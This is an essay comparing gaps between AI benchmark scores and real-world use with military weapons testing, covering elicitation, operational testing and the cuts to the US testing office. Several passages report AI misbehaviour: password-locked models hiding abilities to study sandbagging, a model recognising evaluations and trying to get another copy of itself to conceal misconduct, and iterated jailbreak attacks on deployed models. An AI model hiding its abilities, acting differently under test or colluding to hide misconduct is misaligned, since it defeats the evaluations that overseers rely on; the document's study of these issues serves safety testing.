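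Independence is also a generous assumption, because a model tends to solve some tasks every time and others never, as METR found with GPT-5. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a model always solves 50, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its average is still 60%, but it solves 69% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 51% in all five. Retrying helps much less than it would if attempts were independent, and relying on every answer is much safer for a user who knows which tasks the model always solves.

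Real results look more like this mixture. On Humanity's Last Exam, the six models solved an average of 41.7% of the questions in one long attempt. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. When the researchers split the same number of tokens among ten shorter attempts, at least one was correct for 60.6% of the questions. Each short attempt had a tenth of the tokens, which accounts for some of the shortfall, but the models probably could not have solved many of the questions in any number of attempts.

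Splitting the budget can even lower the score. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so a tester who wants a high lower bound on a model's ability has to try both.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

C is normally unknown, so nobody can say how much a tester has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models with a known ability and then hiding it. Their "password-locked" models answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. The researchers then measured how much of the hidden ability a tester could recover without the password.

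To make one, they took a model of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and in most cases first trained it to do a task well. They then trained it on prompts with the password paired with strong answers, and prompts without the password paired with answers from a much weaker model. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. The score with the password gave them a known level to aim for, although the model's true ability might have been higher.

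They tried to recover the ability mainly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples:

| What the tester has | What the tester does | How much ability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | Trains the model to imitate them | Nearly all on code, mathematics and multiple choice; clearly less on explaining faults |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | The same | More than the weaker model can do, but often far less than with the password |
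| No demonstrations, but a way to mark answers | Rewards the model's better answers | Most of it on code and explaining faults, if the locked model's answers are good enough to start from |

For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one contains little information. Training on one subject also restored ability in others, even when each subject had a different password.

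The failures matter more for safety testing. Reward-based training can only strengthen good answers that the model sometimes gives. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a very weak model, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Reward-based training recovered nothing from a model trained to produce random text without the password. Training on weak demonstrations, however many, left performance below the hidden level. A tester who suspects that a model is better than any human expert has no good demonstrations to give it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

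These locks were also probably easier to open than a naturally hidden ability would be to uncover. The model only had to learn to look for the password. Its weak answers came from a model trained to imitate the strong one, so training with rewards had something to build on. In a separate experiment with tiny models, locks built in from the start took two to four times as much data to open as locks added after training. The method also cannot show what a model might gain from tools. The researchers had made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts.

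*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a stronger lock called circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. The assumption is that this makes the ability harder to recover.

The recovery method in that study compares the model's internal activity when it hides the ability with its activity when it does not, to find the parts of the model involved in hiding it. The password would give the cleanest comparison, but a tester who knew it would not need the method. The researchers instead used the locked model with a "prefill", in which the tester supplies the start of the model's response. A prefill needs no demonstrations or training, and it brings back part of the hidden ability. The method still requires access to the model's inner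 workings, which outside evaluators often do not have.

### Academic papers and outdated models

Readers can also underestimate AI because the research they read covers old models. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that academic papers seldom describe their test set-ups, also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available. They used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model on the market at the time of the test.

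The median difference across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The difference grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. Of 8,775 papers from 2025, 810 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, although most of those listed the model only as "ChatGPT", which was counted as GPT-3.5 in the audit.

The size of the median is less certain than its direction. Most papers do not give test dates, so the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year lowers the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that give a date, the median was 3.52. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the median for the undated papers may be different.

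Testing an old model is a different problem from under-elicitation, since even a perfect test of GPT-4 would provide little evidence about a model from 2026. When a reader takes the result as a statement about "AI", the errors from both problems add up. Only 36 of the 3,052 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could check in full, about 1%, reported every setting that applied to their model.

In the audit, papers with negative conclusions about AI tested models about as close to the best available as papers with positive conclusions did. The audit therefore does not support the idea that academic findings of AI failure come from weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not repeat any of the experiments with a newer model, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change.

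### What a developer has to disclose

A lower bound can be true but useless. "At least 5%" is true of a model that could reach 95% with a better test. To use the figure, readers need to know how hard the testers tried and whether more effort was still raising the score when they stopped.

The checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose has 13 items, but the core is only about two sentences long: the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. AISI also asks for the limits on tokens, turns, money and time. For a safety decision, the experiments above suggest adding:

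- the test date, and whether the model could refuse, since a refusal can look like inability
- how much effort went into improving the prompts, harness and tools
- the score at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it was still rising at the limit
- the number of attempts, any feedback between them, and who or what picked the final answer
- any fine-tuning, and whether the demonstrations came from somebody better at the task than the model appeared to be
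- how the testers scored attempts in which the model cheated

Outsiders cannot easily check all of this. When METR assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the tools and resources available to the model. If a developer is wrong about how thoroughly it has tested its model, an outside assessment can repeat the mistake.

Disclosure also does not cover methods that nobody has invented yet. For those, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means introducing protective measures before measured capability reaches the dangerous level. AISI's cybersecurity results give an idea of how large the buffer might have to be. If a developer considered a 14-hour time horizon dangerous but tested with only 2.5 million tokens, the model could reach that level while its measured horizon was still about 2 hours. The buffer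 would have to be a factor of seven just to cover the limited token budget.

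## Operational testing as the military remedy

Better elicitation brings a test score closer to the most a model can do, but it doesn't show what ordinary users will get from the model. Armed forces have a separate kind of test to find out what ordinary troops will get from a weapon.

### Developmental and operational testing

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes two kinds of testing. Developmental testing helps engineers find faults while they are designing a system and check whether it meets its technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing measures whether "representative personnel" can accomplish a mission with the system, in the environment where the force plans to use it and under conditions as close to combat as possible. The evaluators are supposed to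 be independent of the developer.

The Air Force has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing separate. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. Even after an aircraft passes both, ordinary units may need several years before they can use and maintain it in all its intended missions.

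The Navy's home firings of the Sparrow missile met only part of the definition of an operational test. The crews and maintenance were representative, but the targets were probably too easy, so the firings revealed the unreliable equipment but not the aircrew problem.

An evaluator's independence matters because the evaluator decides what counts as success. The Army scored Patriot's firings itself, and it also wanted the weapon to work.

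### The US testing office and the cuts of 2025

In 1983, the US Congress created the independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, traces the decision to years of embarrassing weapons failures. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam, and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office, according to a critical letter to the Pentagon published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The armed services still conduct the tests, but the director oversees them and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so a service that wants a weapon can't be the only judge of it.

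In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says a review found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

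The office has since regained some posts. The rows of a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. They add up to only 89 before the cuts, so the table probably leaves some posts out. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of cancellations and mergers. On the table's figures, there were about three programmes per post before the cuts and nearly six just after them. If the office still oversaw 173 programmes in January 2026, there were just under four per post.

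GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Some staff had to cover unfamiliar kinds of weapons, and the end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff also feared that the services would use a faster purchasing route to avoid some operational tests. Only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. The warning that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults comes mainly from the office's own staff, who know the work but also have an interest in the office's size. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

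The public has also lost easy access to the results. DOT&E issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by the end of July the Pentagon had removed all the annual reports from the office's public pages. POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the site but no longer linked, and republished them. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported two weeks later that readers needed a Pentagon access card. An official said access was restricted because foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses in detail from the reports. Publishing test results does carry this risk, but critics point out that the law requires an unclassified version.

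### What the Pentagon asks of people who test AI

The National Academies concluded that the sharp split between developmental and operational testing does not work for AI. Once in use, a model is certain to encounter conditions that were missing from its training data. It might mislabel an object that was not in that data, and someone might then choose a target based on the label. Testing therefore has to continue after the system enters service. Operators need to record the model's inputs and outputs, notice when its performance drops, retrain it, and test the new version on both the old and new conditions. For this, aircraft need recording equipment and a data connection, and the connection may not be available at a remote base in wartime.

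In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced frameworks for four areas of testing (CDAO 2024). The definitions below follow its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), and the faults are hypothetical examples from a chatbot for aircraft mechanics.

| Area of testing | What testers examine | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's performance on measures that matter for the mission | It confuses two similar parts |
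| Systems integration | Whether the model works reliably and securely inside the larger system | The software gives it an outdated manual |
| Human-systems integration | Whether it helps people understand their situation, decide and act | Mechanics believe a confident wrong answer |
| Operation | Representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries | The enemy jams the connection and repairs stop |

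A benchmark score covers at most the first row. A chatbot could pass there and still fail in any of the others.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why testers can't try everything. Model outputs are hard to predict, a small change in the input can alter them, and developers change the systems quickly, so a test result in one situation is a weak guide to performance in the next. The guidebook recommends that testers get involved from the start of development, while changes are still inexpensive, and make sure they can feasibly test each requirement. It also recommends that they examine how people and machines work together, including whether people trust the system too much or too little. The first edition mostly leaves generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to later editions.

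In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025), O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, compares language model benchmarks to developmental testing and cites a December 2024 Pentagon manual on operational testing of AI. An operational test should vary what a benchmark usually holds fixed, such as the user's expertise, workload and deadline. It should also include typos, jargon, false assumptions, and obsolete or conflicting documents. Some questions should have "no" or "I don't know" as the right answer, because training on human ratings encourages models to agree with people. For each task, testers should record success and time with and without the model.

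Even six factors with three settings each give 729 combinations, and O'Brien accepts that evaluators have to choose the ones that matter most for the mission.

### Proposals for field testing

Outside defence, *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes field testing, in which researchers observe people using an AI system over several sessions under partly controlled conditions. Researchers would randomly assign hundreds or thousands of people to versions of the system in a protected online environment, keep logs, and ask participants what they did with the answers. Repeated sessions matter because people change how they use a chatbot as they get to know it. The paper also proposes having attackers look for failures and using field tests to measure how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

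Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) show in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* that such a test can produce different answers from a standard one. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those the same models gave in a standard test without user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in the standard test but 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one medical question, the models gave all four possible answers in users' accounts, including some they never gave in the standard test.

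Chatbots can draw on a user's saved memories or search history, which probably explains much of the difference. The size of the effect on benchmark scores in general is unclear, because Wang and colleagues chose questions on which the models' answers already varied. The study also used older models and had users paste in a researcher's question, which differs from asking their own.

Using people's own accounts raises a privacy problem, since the history that makes the test realistic may include health worries or family disputes. New accounts would protect participants but lack that history. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI companies give researchers anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble those of real users. In their experiment, models that received a short invented profile gave recommendations at least as varied as those in real accounts. But equally varied answers may still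 differ from the ones real users get, so researchers would still need some real users for comparison.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) applies the military sequence to AI models that might hide their aims. The memorandum comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It advises defence and intelligence agencies to test such models in controlled settings first, then repeat the tests in realistic ones, starting with low-stakes work such as automating documents. Agencies would return a model to controlled testing if it showed any worrying behaviour. The memorandum also recommends that agencies set acceptable failure rates before testing begins. Fixing the scoring rule in advance prevents anyone from choosing one after seeing which gives the better result, as the Army could with Patriot.

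### An operational test of a chatbot

The medical, laboratory and programming trials described earlier already have many features of an operational test. As a further example, suppose that a city wants a chatbot to help residents claim housing benefit. The specification might look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Users | 750 adults who resemble likely claimants, with no training in using the chatbot |
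| Task | Complete a claim for a fictional household, which in some cases is not eligible |
| Tools | Their own phones, the city's website, and the exact version of the chatbot that residents will get |
| Time | One hour, with the option of returning the next day |
| Outcome | A correct claim, or a correct decision not to claim, as judged by caseworkers who do not know who had the chatbot |
| Comparison group | A random half of the users, with the same website but no chatbot |

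Caseworkers know the right answer when the households are fictional, but participants may take less care than people who need the money. The city could follow up with a smaller trial on real claims, with a caseworker checking each one before it counts.

The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the city wants to detect. If 35% of people succeed without the chatbot, 750 participants give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. Detecting a rise to 40% with the same probability would take about 2,900.

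Cost is a common objection to such tests. At the $12 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, one-hour sessions for 750 people would cost $9,000, plus the caseworkers' and researchers' time. Hiring 750 programmers for eight hours each at $50 an hour would cost $300,000. Even with the cheaper kind of study, Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys, and they ruled out a field test of a 514-question benchmark because of the cost. The traditional military sequence partly addresses the problem by using cheap tests to reject poor systems and saving the expensive test for those that might enter service.

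### Models that change during the trial

A weapon may stay in service for decades, but an AI company may replace its model before a slow trial ends. The results may then apply to a model that nobody can use any more. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, models' time horizons more than triple in six months.

O'Brien replies that most of the work goes into designing the test, and testers can reuse the design. They keep the system fixed during one round and repeat the round after each update. A standing panel would make this faster, because users would already be recruited when a new model came out. The closest existing proposal is Schwartz and colleagues' testing hubs, where members of the public would enrol in field tests and organisations would bring the questions they want answered.

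Members of a standing panel would become more practised than ordinary users, so the results could improve even if the model did not. The organisers could replace some members each round, and randomly give half the panel the old model and half the new one. Both halves would have had the same practice, so a difference between them would come from the model. METR made this kind of comparison in its November trial of two Anthropic models, though without a standing panel.

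### A model without a single mission

An operational test needs a mission, but a general-purpose model has no single mission. People use the same chatbot to write letters, fix software and ask about chest pain. Evaluators who tested it on housing-benefit claims would learn little about how well it works for any of these uses.

A company already holds records of what people ask, and could use them to find the most common uses and test those with real participants. The records are cheap and cover the newest model, but they have no comparison group. They also usually end with the conversation, so they would not show whether a claimant got the benefit. Analysing them raises the same privacy problem as testing in people's own accounts, although a company could publish only totals for broad categories of use.

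An average weighted by how common each use is can hide failures in rare uses. Suppose people succeed in 80% of ordinary conversations but only 30% of medical emergencies, and emergencies make up 1% of use. The average is 79.5%, barely below the rate for ordinary conversations. Testers therefore need to report each use separately and include rare uses where failure is dangerous.

Many organisations that adopt a model have a mission for it. A city knows what its benefits chatbot is for and who will use it, so it can run an operational test even if the model's developer cannot foresee that use. Nobody knows this in advance about a person who opens a general chatbot at home, so the developer or an independent testing body would have to run those tests.

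## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

If an AI model's gap between test and use has the same causes as a weapon's, the military cases should predict what happens in AI. They suggest three predictions:

- Delivered capability should fall at each step from test to use.
- Training the users should recover only the part of the loss that the users cause.
- First estimates should come down when somebody independent scores the results under real conditions.

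### Does capability fall at every step?

The Sparrow missile fits this prediction even better than the Navy's stage table suggests. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports kill rates of 80% to 90% in early development tests and a forecast of 71% from operational tests. In combat from 1965 to 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows and made about 27 kills, a rate of 8%. The testers had handled their missiles carefully and fired almost all of them at high-flying drones that did not manoeuvre. Many of these drones had artificially strengthened radar returns. When a missile failed, the testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test instead of the design.

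The Oxford trial of medical advice also fits the comparison. The chatbots recognised 94.9% of the cases on their own, but fewer than 34.5% of users did so with their help. Coding agents also score lower when maintainers judge their work than on automated tests, but part of that drop comes from the maintainers' stricter standard rather than from a loss between test and use.

In one exception, novices with chatbots scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam than the best model did alone, although some novices may have found answers online.

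When every stage has to work, adding a stage can only lower the total. But a person may succeed even when the chatbot is wrong, as in the Oxford trial. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a person independently answers 40% correctly. If both must be right, the person succeeds 24% of the time. If either is enough, because the person can recognise a correct answer on seeing it, they succeed 76% of the time. The prediction therefore holds when the user and the model must both do their part, as with a pilot and a missile, but can fail when one can make up for the other.

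### What training can recover

By the Navy's figures, near-perfect crews would have raised the Sparrow's combat success rate only from 13% to about 19%. The missile's later record is consistent with this. In 1972, three years after Topgun opened, the Sparrow was still a disappointment to both services. Angevine reports that two thirds of the Sparrows they fired malfunctioned, a problem that better flying could not fix.

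Training can recover more than the part of the loss that users cause if it teaches them to choose a better tool. Navy Phantom crews shot down 24 enemy aircraft in the last 13 months of major combat and lost two of their own. Topgun's instructors had urged students to avoid the Sparrow and use the heat-seeking Sidewinder, which accounted for 23 of the 24 kills. The Navy's newest Sidewinder succeeded in 23 of 50 firings. The Air Force could not fit that version to its launchers and made 30 of its 48 kills with the Sparrow.

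Training's share of the Navy's success is still in dispute. Angevine considers training the key difference and notes that Air Force crews said the same in interviews after the war. But the two services also flew different missions. According to HistoryNet, 65% of Air Force losses were aircraft fighting from a defensive position, compared with 20% of Navy and Marine losses.

*Why America's Air-to-Air Kill Ratio Dropped So Much During the Vietnam War* (2025) gives the Air Force a higher kill ratio than the Navy by 1973, 15 to 1 against 8.7 to 1. Those ratios are doubtful because the article's own totals for fights between fighters, about 193 enemy aircraft for 76 American ones, come to only 2.5 to 1.

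For AI, a direct test would be to train members of the public to use a chatbot and then repeat the Oxford trial with them. The existing evidence on training is weaker. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short workshop improved how school students handled a chatbot's answers in a science task. The researchers compared existing classes, which may have differed beforehand, and tested the students two days later, so the effect may not last.

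*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared groups of users on 20 measures and found one significant difference, which it attributes to AI literacy. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent measures would produce at least one such difference by chance 64% of the time.

Training would also have to teach users when to reject an answer, which even experts find hard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model's advice came with a source that supported it, their rate of adopting correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their rate of resisting incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%.

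The gain on correct advice is 43 points and the loss on incorrect advice is 57. On these figures, a supporting source helps only if the model is right in more than 57% of the disagreements where either it or the physician is right. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have said it did because they already believed the answer.

### Does independent scoring lower the first estimate?

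The Army lowered its estimate of Patriot's success rate in 1991 from 96% to 59% as critics demanded evidence, and Israeli assessments were lower still. METR's code reviews are a similar case in AI, where maintainers accepted far fewer changes than had passed the tests.

Riegler and colleagues give another example from attempts to bypass the safeguards of two models. An automated judge rated 40% of 225 attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a researcher who read the responses found no usable harmful content in any of them. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researcher's review lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 45.8%. The researcher belonged to the team and worked alone, so the review was more careful than the automated scoring but not independent. Two automated graders using a published rubric put the success rate against Claude at about 5% and 12%.

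Other checks would raise the first estimate. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models larger budgets, the models solved cybersecurity tasks they had failed under the usual limits. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found tests that rejected correct solutions.

Whether independent testing raises or lowers a score probably depends on what was wrong with the first estimate. An army that has bought a weapon wants it to score well, so independent testers should tend to lower the score. A developer that would have to delay a profitable model if it proved dangerous has less reason to look for the model's full ability, so independent testers should tend to raise the score. The known cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to investigate a score that looks too good than one that looks about right.

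### Errors in both directions

Weapons seldom perform better in combat than their makers promised, but expert users can get better results from an AI model than its test score predicts, even when ordinary users get worse ones.

Riegler and colleagues show how much one model's results can vary with the tools it is given. They planted nine flaws in a program and asked a very small model to find them. On its own, the model could not make the program crash on any of the flaws and cited the right line for only two. With the team's hand-built tools for spotting suspicious code and checking for crashes, the same model found all nine. The team had refined those tools on the same program through five versions, so the tools might do much worse on another program. A buyer could not tell from either score what to expect from the model.

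Weapons can also perform better than expected. In May 2023, Ukrainian forces used a Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian hypersonic missile that Vladimir Putin had called invincible. Defense One's *Ukraine downed a hypersonic missile with a Patriot* (2023) reports that the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which makes missiles for the system, credited software upgrades. He had an interest in saying so, and an upgraded Patriot is arguably a different weapon from the one the Army fired in 1991.

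Results also vary between users of the same kind of weapon. Patt told Congress (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024) that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers achieved about 50% efficiency, while units that waited for companies to change the software struggled to reach 20%.

Skilled users can get more than others from both weapons and models, but the upper limit is better known for weapons. Engineers can calculate roughly how far a shell will fly, and no crew can double that distance through skill. Nobody can do the same calculation for a model, so skilled users may get much better results than a low test score suggests.

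### A requirement and a mission

Engineers build a weapon to meet a written requirement, which gives the expected capability a definite value. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, had to land within 10 metres of its target. A general-purpose model has no such requirement, so it is often unclear what to measure its delivered capability against.

Armed forces also use weapons in roles their designers did not intend. The Phantom began as an interceptor for defending the fleet, and Patriot as an anti-aircraft weapon. Both performed worse in their new roles than people expected. Buying a general-purpose AI model for a particular job carries a similar risk.

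An organisation can remove most of this difficulty by writing its own requirement, as in the benefits chatbot example, but a developer cannot write one for every use.

### Wear and identical copies

A missile deteriorates as aircraft carry it. According to Naval Air Systems Command, ships' crews had to remove each Sparrow for testing after 10 flights and again after 20. Copies of an AI model do not wear out, and every copy of one version has the same weights.

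Every copy of a model has the same faults, which makes models easier to test in one respect but makes their errors harder to guard against. If two missiles each fail 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail only 4% of the time. But if a model is wrong about a drug, asking a second copy may just produce the same error, and millions of users can receive the same wrong advice.

However, users do not all get the same system. Companies update models, offer different versions to paying customers and connect them to different tools. In the experiment with people's own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, the models mentioned Tesla much less often than in the standard test. In the student workshop study, some participants had to use a different chatbot because of access problems. This variation comes from configuration and updates, which a buyer can identify by recording the exact version and settings,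 whereas the Navy had to inspect every missile.

### A model may recognise a test

Unlike a missile on a test range, a model might behave differently because it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

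Testers can make a weapon look better than it is, as the Sparrow's testers did, and an AI model can produce a similar effect by adapting to the test. In both cases, the score is a poor guide to later behaviour.

The comparison fails on the remedy. If people are making a weapon look good, an independent testing office can choose harder targets and count every failure. But a model that can detect tests may also detect the independent office's tests. Realistic conditions help in both cases, but a tester of models also has to ask whether the model could distinguish the test from real use. METR believes that answering this kind of question takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a standard pre-release evaluation does not provide.

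### When a shortfall is good news

A commander wants to close a capability gap, but a safety team worried about novices making viruses is glad to find a gap between an AI's test scores and what users obtain from it. The team also cares more about the most skilled likely user than the average one.

Suppose that 100 novices each have a 0.01% chance of carrying out an attack with a model's help, and one expert has a 40% chance. The average chance is about 0.4%, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 41%, almost all of it from the expert. With enough novices, though, a successful attack becomes likely even without an expert. Ten thousand such novices would have a 63% chance of at least one success if their attempts were independent.

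Armed forces make the same reversal when they assess an enemy's weapons. They would be unwise to plan for the enemy's average crew on an average day. Anyone assessing dangerous AI abilities should take the same approach, because underestimating a threat can be a serious mistake. Trials with ordinary users are still useful because they measure how much risk comes from the larger group of unskilled people.

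### Guided shells under Russian jamming

The largest difference between the Sparrow or Patriot and most uses of AI is that the weapons face an enemy. Excalibur shows how quickly an opponent can make a test result obsolete.

In early 2014 the US Army tested a new version of the shell at Yuma, Arizona. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reports 97% reliability and a median miss of 2 metres. The shell met its accuracy requirement with and without GPS jamming. In Ukraine, accuracy collapsed within months:

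| Where the figures come from | Early hit rate | Later hit rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by the Washington Post | over 50% | under 10% | several months in 2023 |
| A report described to the New York Times, covering nearly 3,000 shells | 55% | 6% | January to August 2023 |
| Patt's written testimony, crediting the British analyst Jack Watling | 70% | 6% | six weeks |

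The Washington Post published its account in May 2024, and Kyiv Post relayed the New York Times figures. The longer period is probably more accurate, since Defense One (2024) quotes Patt himself saying the fall took "a few months".

The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The Ukrainian assessment cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells later and that nobody saw where many of them landed. The reported costs also do not quite match the hit rates. The cost of a successful strike supposedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, when one shell in 19 was hitting. That implies a price of $100,000 per shell. At that price, the earlier cost implies that one shell in three was hitting, well below the 55% hit rate.

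Jamming may not be the only cause. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that guided shells from other countries, including some that did not use GPS, also became less effective for unclear reasons. Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have entered inaccurate target positions or skipped some of the time-consuming preparation, and notes that nobody has explained what counted as a hit. In the Sparrow table's terms, some of the loss may be due to the crew. The figures do not necessarily contradict the test at Yuma, because none of these accounts identifies the version that Ukraine fired, and the Russian jamming may have been stronger than the Army's or of a different kind.

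Ukraine's guided bombs went through more rounds of jamming and upgrades. The American JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, arrived in February 2023. Within weeks, Russian jamming made some of the bombs miss by up to three quarters of a mile. The manufacturer delivered improved kits in May, and the Russians increased their jamming. The hit rate reached a low in July, though it was over 60% for much of the year. Another American bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target almost 90% of the time. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* says JDAMs and Excalibur shells are reportedly hitting their targets again after changes in technique.

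Patriot has had similar reversals. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) cites Financial Times figures showing that Ukraine intercepted 37% of ballistic missiles in August 2025 but only 6% in September, after Russia changed how the missiles approach their targets.

*Iskander*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, urges caution with such averages. Of 345 Russian attacks with two types of ballistic missile, Ukraine shot down none of the missiles in 273 and all or most of them in only 18. The interception rate of 24% over all the missiles therefore describes very few of the attacks. Ukraine also had only six Patriot batteries, so many of the targets may not have had one nearby, and most of the failures may not be evidence of how well Patriot works.

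### Who is the enemy in AI use?

An army cannot rely on last quarter's hit rate, because the enemy studies its weapons and adapts to them. In ordinary use of an AI model, usually nobody is trying to make it fail. A clerk summarising a file may have vague instructions or missing pages, but these difficulties do not change in response to the model. If a city measures its benefits chatbot's performance in March, it can expect similar results in June as long as the model, the users and the rules stay the same.

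Some ordinary uses do have opponents. People may alter insurance claims to get past a model that screens them, or plant text on a web page to redirect an agent that reads it. A score from a test that doesn't include such opponents is like Excalibur's accuracy before it faced jamming.

Misuse always involves an opponent, but who that is depends on whose success is being measured. For someone who wants a chatbot's help with a cyberattack, the model is the weapon and the developer's safeguards are the jamming. The developer is instead testing the safeguards, and the opponent is an attacker who adapts to them.

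Riegler and colleagues simulated the second situation with five small models that attacked GPT-4o's safeguards, shared what worked and altered their most successful prompts over 15 rounds. The automated judge rated about 33% of their attacks as successful in the first two rounds and about 66% from the eighth round on. The manual reading showed that these rates were too high, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. A test that used only a fixed list of prompts would have missed the increase. But the same method produced no usable harmful content from Claude Sonnet 4.

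Developers can also respond faster than weapons makers. They can change the safeguards on a hosted model for every user at once, while the improved JDAM kits took about three months to reach Ukraine. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, reportedly because there was a way to bypass their safeguards. The government lifted the order in under three weeks, after its researchers tested the safeguards. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall or repair the copies.

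### Decades and months

Patriot dates from the 1970s, and Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) reports that nearly 20 countries allied with the United States now have it. Even a slow investigation is useful when a weapon stays in service this long. RUSI attributes part of the great improvement in missile defence since 1991 to work on Patriot's failures in the Gulf War.

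Newer models may replace the one tested in an AI study before anyone can act on the results. Riegler and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in January 2026, and newer models had superseded both by mid-2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they grow by a factor of 32 during an 18-month trial.

An old measurement remains partly useful if the loss comes mainly from the users, because people's habits change more slowly than models do. Based on the rough stage factors for the Oxford trial, a model that recognised every fully described case would have raised users' success only from 34.5% to about 36%. This estimate holds only if a newer model changes nothing else. A model that asks better questions would also improve users' descriptions, so the factors would have to be measured again even if the list of stages remains useful.

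The difference in pace is also smaller in wartime than the age of the weapons suggests. Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for only about two weeks before the enemy finds countermeasures. Equipment may last for decades, but a measurement of how well it works against an active enemy can go out of date faster than a test of an AI model.

### Element by element

| Element of the military gap | AI counterpart | How well they match |
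|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | A buyer's specification for one use | Well for an organisation with a definite task; poorly for a general chatbot |
| Test under controlled conditions | Benchmark with complete questions | Well, although a model may also have seen the answers |
| Aircraft, radar and launcher | Harness, tools and token budget | Well; either can limit or raise what the central part achieves |
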